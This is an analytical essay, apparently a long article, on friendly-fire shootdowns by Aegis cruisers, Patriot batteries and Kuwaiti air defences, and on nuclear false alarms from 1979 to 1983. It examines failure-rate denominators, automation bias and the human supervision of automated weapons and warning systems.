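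Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets. The first jet had been refuelling others, and its two crew members watched the missile change course towards them. They ejected before it struck, and rescuers picked them up. The pilot of the second jet switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

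At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had labelled a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, a duty officer with the authority to stop an engagement, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. Both launches came within about a minute, so even a prompt order could have been too late for the second jet. The delay left the third jet and anyone else still in the air at risk.

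### Whose error was it in 2024?

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake. It mentions no equipment fault. Joint training had indeed been limited, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group.

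The full investigation was less one-sided. It found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent", but it listed the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was a software fault affecting ships "across the board", not just cruisers. Another said that correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident had cost over $55 million. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The amount spent on Aegis suggests that the equipment played more than an incidental part in the shootdown.

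The Vincennes crew were wrong about altitude when the machine was right, whereas the Gettysburg crew failed to correct the machine's error. Counting the machine's errors separately from the crew's shows this difference, which a single tally of "human error" would hide by counting one error for each ship.

The distinction matters when deciding what to automate. Software that read the altitude directly from the Vincennes's radar would have detected that the aircraft was climbing, but it might still have fired if its programmers had copied the standing instructions. Software that acted on the Gettysburg's track labels would have relied on the same false information as the crew, with no obvious reason to hold fire.

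People on the Gettysburg also made mistakes. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, and some people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The most consequential human failure may have come earlier, when those who knew about the IFF faults did not make sure the next watch and the captain knew. A test of how well a crew identifies aircraft in two minutes would not detect this kind of failure, which involves maintenance and communication over days or weeks.

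The captain's later career does not settle the question either. Marine Corps Times says that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. Navy officials have declined to publish what action they took against individuals.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

An incident in March 2026 may have involved much less automation. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the American campaign against Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to mistaken fire from Kuwaiti air defences during an Iranian attack. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cited a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot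 had fired three missiles at the jets.

If that account is right, a pilot made the same kind of error as the Gettysburg's crew three times. The pilot may have been close enough to see the jets. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) discusses footage that seems to show an attack within visual range, but nobody had confirmed that it was genuine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that it was also unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, so no one can say how much of the error was the pilot's.

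As of early October 2026, no final findings on the loss of three US F-15Es appear to be public. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service lists the jets as losses to friendly fire, which confirms the type of loss but not its cause. It is sensible to wait for the details, because first accounts can be wrong. In his first public account of the 1988 shootdown, Crowe said the airliner was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Fogarty contradicted all three claims.

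### Why the two cruisers give no failure rate

After the Gettysburg incident an analyst told American Homefront Project (2025) that accidental shootdowns are rare, and that the last one had been the Vincennes. This can be true only of warships, because Patriot batteries on land shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. "Rare" also needs a denominator, and the 1988 inquiry offers several candidates. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air-traffic control centre, or about 7,600 a month at the same pace. Adding Flight 655 to the challenges gives three very different figures for the same shootdown:

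| Denominator | Shootdown rate |
|---|---|
| Airliners that US ships challenged | 1 in 3 |
| All aircraft that US ships challenged | 1 in 151 |
| Commercial flights in the region | 1 in about 7,600 |

None of these is a failure rate for Aegis crews. The USS Spruance, which issued the most challenges, did not have Aegis, and many of the airliners never came near an American warship. The period also ended in a disaster, so any rate from it overestimates the rate for ordinary months.

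There is no count of how often crews examined a doubtful contact and rightly held fire. A few such cases are on record because Fogarty was looking for background. The day before the shootdown, the USS Halsey warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without shooting. In June, the USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai and ordered it to turn, which brought it close to another airliner. This mistake was a false alarm of a sort, but nobody fired, and it led only to a protest and a letter of apology.

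The 2024 numbers are no better for calculating a failure rate. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. Those attacks could be the denominator of a miss rate. A false-alarm rate would require the number of friendly and neutral aircraft that crews correctly left alone, including every jet that landed safely on a carrier, and the Navy has not published it. The numerator is also debatable because the Gettysburg's crew targeted three friendly jets, fired at two and hit one. The three mistakes shared a cause, so they are not three independent failures.

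Two incidents would be too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, even if the amount of activity were known exactly. If such shootdowns happen independently, two are statistically compatible with a long-run average between about 0.24 and 7.2 over the same amount of activity, a thirtyfold range. The Navy could learn much more from near misses and correct decisions. Fogarty's team recovered every track and button press from the Vincennes's tapes, and similar recordings from uneventful days would let analysts count how often crews correctly held fire.

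## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar. Nobody has published a usable denominator for calculating the failure rate of the two Aegis cruisers, but for the Patriots the US military released both the number of coalition flights and the number of times the batteries engaged a target. The two shootdowns give several failure rates, depending on the denominator, and the highest is more than 200,000 times the lowest.

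### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. The computer classifies each object the radar detects, using its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The screens show a different symbol for each class, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signals).

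Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works in lower airspace where objects are easier to confuse. The mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence what the computer does next. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast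 for a person to manage each step of an interception.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and neighbouring countries to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that they had no air-defence role, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if the computer classified it as a missile.

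Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado had to intervene. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) puts the time at about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different points. The ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because the RAF's investigators worked in parallel with the US Army's and had statements from American witnesses.

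### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado with a crew of two was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading directly at the battery. The system queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and received no reply. The soldiers fired, and both airmen died instantly.

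The software followed its rules when it classified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had written very broad criteria to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and the Tornado met them. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. In signal detection terms, the software had a lax threshold for classifying an object as a missile.

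The Tornado most likely did not respond to the battery's IFF queries because of a power failure in its IFF equipment, which may not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The battery was sending queries in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Those codes would have helped only if the Mode 1 part of the Tornado's equipment was still working.

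The crew also knew very little about the aircraft around them. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link and could reach their battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Ministry of Defence says Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

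US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That description is fair given the information the crew had. Their evidence was the missile symbol and the missing IFF reply, but the computer had already used the missing reply to choose the symbol, so checking the IFF again could add little. After the 2026 losses over Kuwait, a former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly identification goes on to identify the other aircraft by eye, a second source of evidence that the Patriot crew did not have.

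### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the other battery had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one, so a human made the most obvious misidentification in this incident.

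It is less clear how the Patriot's software had classified the F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery locked on in preparation for firing, which suggests that the computer was treating the aircraft as a target. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth as writing that "more than a few" aircrews had to take evasive action or call for help after a Patriot locked on to them. Counts of shootdowns omit these incidents.

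StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the operators had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. No official account confirms this, but if it is true, nobody was supervising the battery.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode then could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which gave people time to check the target again.

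Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. The battalion's command centre agreed, and seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that each report made the other units more confident. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a journalist who had travelled with the battalion, adds that the display predicted the missile would hit the second battery's own position.

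The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare to fire and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The battery launched two missiles, although nobody had separately decided to fire. Central Command found that staff had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

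Accounts differ on what the computers had detected. According to Central Command's summary, operators mistook White's jet for a missile. According to Hawley's later account, electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no object. When the interceptor reached the area, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be there. If Hawley is right, the software did not misidentify an aircraft, so the rate of such errors would be better measured per hour of radar operation than per friendly aircraft.

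The soldiers could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources told him that the interceptors launched before anyone could check it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery received orders to fire at the second F/A-18 in White's flight, whose symbol had also changed to a missile. Its officers had more time, and they checked the flight data and held fire.

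### Two shootdowns, four failure rates

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) during the 30 days of the campaign. About 60 Patriot batteries took part and engaged 11 targets, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly jets. Four rates follow from these figures:

| Denominator | Count | Shootdown rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
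| Engagements | 11 | 18% | When Patriots fired, how often was the victim friendly? |
| Days of operation, added up over all batteries | about 1,800 | 1 in 900 | How often did a battery shoot down a friendly aircraft? |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | How likely was a flight to end in a Patriot shootdown? |
| Possible encounters between a battery and a flight | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million | How often did one chance to make the mistake lead to a death? |

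Hawley uses the 18% figure and calls it unacceptable. It is the right figure for a commander who has just heard that a Patriot has fired and wants to know how likely it is that the shot was a mistake. But it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If the batteries had made the same two mistakes while Iraq fired ten times as many missiles at the defended areas, the figure would have been 2 in 92, or about 2%, and if Iraq had fired none, it would have been 100%. The sample is also very small, and two mistakes in eleven engagements is statistically compatible with a long-run share anywhere from 2% to 52%.

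The rate per sortie is closer to what a pilot would want to know. White named Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003). The figure of one in 20,500 understates the risk near a battery because it includes flights that never came near one. If only a tenth of flights did, the risk for those was about 1 in 2,000. Patriots were also more dangerous to the RAF and the Navy than Iraqi air defences were. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war, and Riggs describes White as the only Navy pilot lost in combat in Iraq.

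The last row needs the most caution. The Defense Science Board wrote that possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriots numbered "in the millions", so that even a very small chance of failure could lead to deaths. Multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 batteries gives about 2.5 million, but this assumes that every battery could have seen every flight, and the batteries were spread over eight countries. The encounters are also not independent. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, criticises conventional risk calculations for treating the events that start an accident as independent. An aircraft with a failed transponder sends no reply to any battery it passes, so counting each encounter as a separate trial makes the system look more reliable than it is.

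Major General Stanley Green, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, used the per-sortie measure before the investigations had finished. He told Stars and Stripes that two shootdowns in more than 15,800 sorties would mean "99.8 percent" of sorties had not been engaged by their own side. He understated his own case, because two in 15,800 is 0.013%, which makes the success rate 99.99%. A rate of 99.8% would have meant about 32 friendly aircraft shot down.

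Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to how well Patriots told friend from foe, because a battery switched off for the whole war would have scored 100% on Green's measure while stopping no missiles. The low rate of shootdowns per friendly flight is also consistent with their high share of engagements. There were about 4,500 friendly flights for each ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged (the Defense Science Board rounds this to 4,000), so 1 shootdown per 20,500 flights is about two shootdowns for every nine missiles engaged.

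All four rates use shootdowns as the numerator, but the software made many more mistakes. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks. During his stay, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. If there were even 200 such tracks, the software gave at least 100 false alarms for each aircraft lost. People, or launchers on standby, kept almost all of them from leading to a shootdown. An exact count is unlikely because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

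### Nine missiles out of nine

The U.S. Army responded to critics in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a statement on its own investigation, saying that Patriots had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged and had undoubtedly saved many lives. The Army had made similar claims after the 1991 war, but a congressional report found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only 9% of Patriot launches. The 2003 claim is better supported. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes that other sensors had observed and one probable success, and it considered the missile defence a substantial success overall.

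This is a miss rate of zero, but it covers only the nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. Green put the total number of Iraqi missile attacks at about 20, some of which "were not engageable". Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, pointed to two cruise missiles that hit Kuwait and, she said, never appeared on Patriot radars. Patriots therefore stopped fewer than half of the missiles Iraq fired. Nine successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four.

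Success against missiles does not excuse the shootdowns either, because a loose threshold for firing makes both more likely. The nine interceptions would excuse the two mistakes only if narrower criteria or waiting longer to fire would have let missiles through. In the Tornado's case, the RAF board thought criteria fitted to the Iraqi threat would have been better.

### A supervisor with little to do

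The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had tried hard enough to fix it. Patriots, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft often did not share their tracks or identify which ones referred to the same object, so a battery could be left to rely on its own data. The Board also criticised the batteries' largely automatic operation, in which operators learned to trust the software. That would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

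Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. A member of the later Army investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley argues that someone who watches a machine do the work for weeks gets little practice at doing it, and that people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

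When the alarm comes, the operator must first work out which aircraft are nearby and what they are doing. Someone who had been making the decisions all along would already know. By the time the operator has caught up, the minute available to decide may be over, leaving only the system's assessment to act on. Operators also come to trust the system after long periods without trouble. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

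Poor training made this worse. Army investigators criticised it for relying on "rote drills" instead of judgement, and after 1991 the Army had given crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the training courses never covered this. The Army also did not pass on a warning from a battery in Jordan that had seen false missile tracks before the invasion.

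In 2007 Hawley attributed both losses partly to automation bias, which usually means following a machine's wrong advice when evidence to reject it is available. This explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. Evidence about the F/A-18's speed was available on another display. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had little evidence that the computer was wrong, and a more alert or sceptical crew might have fired too. A data link or a rule to wait a few more seconds would probably have helped them more than greater alertness or scepticism.

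There is also evidence that supervisors can sometimes stop such a weapon. The officers to the south spared the second F/A-18 against orders, but they had more time. The day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screens at once. It had lost contact with its battalion and had authority to fire, but its soldiers did not believe the display. They had learned to distrust the system after the fatal mistake. Hawley's argument is strongest where an operator has only seconds and the error looks plausible. He says that specialists like him are good at predicting the kinds of error that people and automation will make together but very weak at predicting how many, so his theory cannot supply a failure rate.

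Hawley does not oppose automation in air defence. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot, and operators who trust the machine too little can cause misses. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley largely agrees, but he thinks reliably supervising such a complex system may be too much to ask of anyone, and certainly of crews who learn mainly by drill.

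### What the armed forces changed

The most drastic change came immediately after White's death, when the US Air Force, which controls Patriot engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in the campaign, so the absence of further shootdowns isn't evidence that the crews or the software had improved. The rule also risked letting ballistic missiles through, because they often leave too little time to ask permission, but luckily there were no more to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

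The U.S. Army said it had given battalion command posts satellite radios and improved the software that identifies objects and matches tracks. Trainers began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach soldiers to question the computer's classification. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that crews check their IFF with a ground or air controller after every take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft.

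Tests gave mixed results. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post modelled on the combat centres of Aegis cruisers. It wanted the larger post because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. Hawley reports that simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", partly because the soldiers in the test were inadequately prepared. A decade later he wrote that such incidents still occurred in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

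He also complained that soldiers moved on before they became truly proficient. In 2025, after Patriots defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked an audience to imagine being the tactical director, a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* quotes him on the years of deployments and waiting before the attack. However well trained a young officer may be, a long wait followed by a sudden attack is the situation Vane described two decades earlier.

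## False missile warnings and the people who rejected them

The Patriot batteries in Iraq faced a few real missiles, so analysts could count both missed missiles and false alarms. Nuclear warning systems have produced only false alarms, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Investigators can count those alarms, but they can't calculate a miss rate without any real attacks.

The best-known false alarms occurred in the United States in November 1979 and June 1980, and in the Soviet Union in September 1983. After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. The record offers weaker support than it seems to for the idea, popular ever since, that people are the reliable part of the system.

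### Seven conferences a day

In 1980, the US warning system used satellites to detect the heat of missile engines and radars to track missiles in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received some satellite and radar data directly.

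When something looked like a missile, duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a "missile display conference". If it might be a threat to North America, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders and started precautions, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, counted the conferences from January 1979 to June 1980:

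| Level | Number in 18 months | Average per year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 3,703 | 2,470 | seven a day |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 147 | 98 | two a week |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | 2.7 | one every four and a half months |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 | never |

The averages do not show how sharply routine conferences rose, from 1,544 in the whole of 1979 to 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Hart and Goldwater do not explain the rise. The figure of 2.7 a year is also imprecise, because four independent events would be consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 a year.

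Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. The count of four is probably right, because a White House memo written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

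The high number of conferences at the lowest level was deliberate. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also detected other sources of heat, which people sorted out afterwards. The first level had a very low threshold, and each later level had a stricter one. A routine conference is therefore a poor example of a "false alarm", because its participants need not have believed that an attack was likely.

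Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar misidentified part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use his "remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles from submarines during training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

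The other two conferences began with faults in NORAD's own computers and communications. NORAD told the senators that such equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. The count is therefore least reliable for equipment faults, which caused the two most serious American alarms.

### November 1979: a simulated attack

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and both Pentagon command centres showed a massive Soviet strike on American nuclear forces and their commanders. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, crews in underground missile bunkers then received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

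The attack was a simulation that programmers had written to look real. Forden and many others blame a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. In its account, NORAD was testing its computers with the simulation when the data somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and said the exact failure could not be reproduced.

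Nothing on the warning screens showed that the attack was simulated. Officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, and neither showed any missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the satellite check came six minutes after the first warning. NORAD staff later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. That may be true, but they had a reason to say so, because they were explaining to a critical senator why nobody had told the president.

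The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism to relatively low tension between the superpowers at the time. During a crisis, people might have doubted the same screens less, as happened with the radar contact on the Vincennes.

### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to check the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Then a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

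A sign of the problem had appeared a week earlier, on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the Maryland centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that a chip that inserts twos does not fully explain the 9,000. NORAD also could not make the suspect chip fail again in later tests, so the official explanation may be incomplete.

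At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft within about two minutes and told them to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed.

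Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), adds that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the boards showing the computer's numbers also showed the sensor readings.

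They still took 33 minutes to end the alert. NORAD had judged the information false by 2:40, according to one of the documents Podvig compares. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer raised the discussion to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers that explanation far too generous, because the higher conference set off more precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result and stayed up for several hours.

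On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers appeared again. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, three days after learning that the system was producing false numbers. SAC ended that alert 17 minutes after the first false number, although the duty officers' conference had finished in four minutes.

Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's caution. Submarine-launched missiles could have destroyed the bombers on the ground within minutes, and starting an engine does not commit anyone to an attack. It makes sense to require less evidence for a step that does little harm and is easy to reverse. But SAC's instruction had been to alert the crews on any indication of attack, which left little to the duty officer's judgment. After June, the instruction under most conditions was to compare NORAD's numbers with the direct sensor data before alerting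 the crews.

At least one senior official seems to have believed a false warning. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He knew the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and he was about a minute from calling the president when Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches.

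The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits the June date much better. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the person closest to the president had accepted the warning until data from other machines changed his mind.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

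Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. His job was to validate warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a probable cause. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and most reflected sunlight would fade on its way through the atmosphere. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The five "launches" would have been different clouds reflecting sunlight in turn, so the later ones added no independent evidence.

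Ground radar was the only real check on the satellites, but it detected missiles later. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar gave up to 15 minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites perhaps 30. So for roughly the first 15 minutes, an empty radar screen would not have ruled out an attack.

Apart from radar, Petrov had two reasons to doubt the warning. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time refining the system's software, and the armed forces had put it into service before it was fully ready. Physics Today adds that the radars showed nothing unusual at the point when they could have detected any missiles.

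Petrov's case is the strongest of the three for human judgement. He had less independent evidence than the Americans, and Soviet leaders feared at the time that a planned NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. But he had no power to launch missiles, and several levels of command stood above him. Accounts differ on whether he withheld the alert or told his superiors that it was false, and the computer may have sent it to the General Staff automatically. Historians dispute whether the Soviet Union would have launched before nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. His decision was good, but nobody can show that it prevented a war.

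### Which check would have worked?

Petrov's argument about numbers would have failed in November 1979, when the simulation showed the massive attack he had learned to expect. Forden similarly asks what might have happened in 1983 if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches. The American officers' check of the satellites would have failed in 1983, because the satellites were the source of the error. The table applies each check to six alarms, the sixth from January 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from an American submarine.

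| Alarm | Too few missiles for a full attack? | Did satellites contradict it? | Did radars contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979, falling rocket part | Yes | Probably | No, radar was the source |
| November 1979, simulated attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| March 1980, Soviet training launches | Yes | No, the launches were real | Not at first |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Only for the first 18 seconds | Yes | Yes |
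| September 1983, sunlight on clouds | Yes | No, a satellite was the source | Yes, but only after some minutes |
| January 1995, research rocket | Yes | Probably | No, radar was the source |

None of the three checks works every time, but in five of the six cases at least one type of sensor contradicted the alarm. Designers of the US system wanted satellites and radars to detect different physical effects so that one source of error would be unlikely to produce false warnings from both. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added another check by using a satellite over the Atlantic to view the same missile fields from a second angle.

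A computer could have done much of the checking in 1979 and 1980. A program that showed an attack only if a satellite or radar had detected missiles would have blocked both alarms in seconds. NORAD later installed similar software, which compared each outgoing message with the data behind it. Such fixes can also fail. NORAD changed its software after 3 June 1980 to catch a repeat of the error, but the change did not catch it in time on 6 June. By 1985 GAO was reporting that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

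Petrov's reasoning would have been harder to automate safely. One line of code could make a program ignore any attack of five missiles or fewer, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with five. Petrov could use this reasoning once, together with his knowledge that the satellites had been rushed into service.

### A perfect record without an attack

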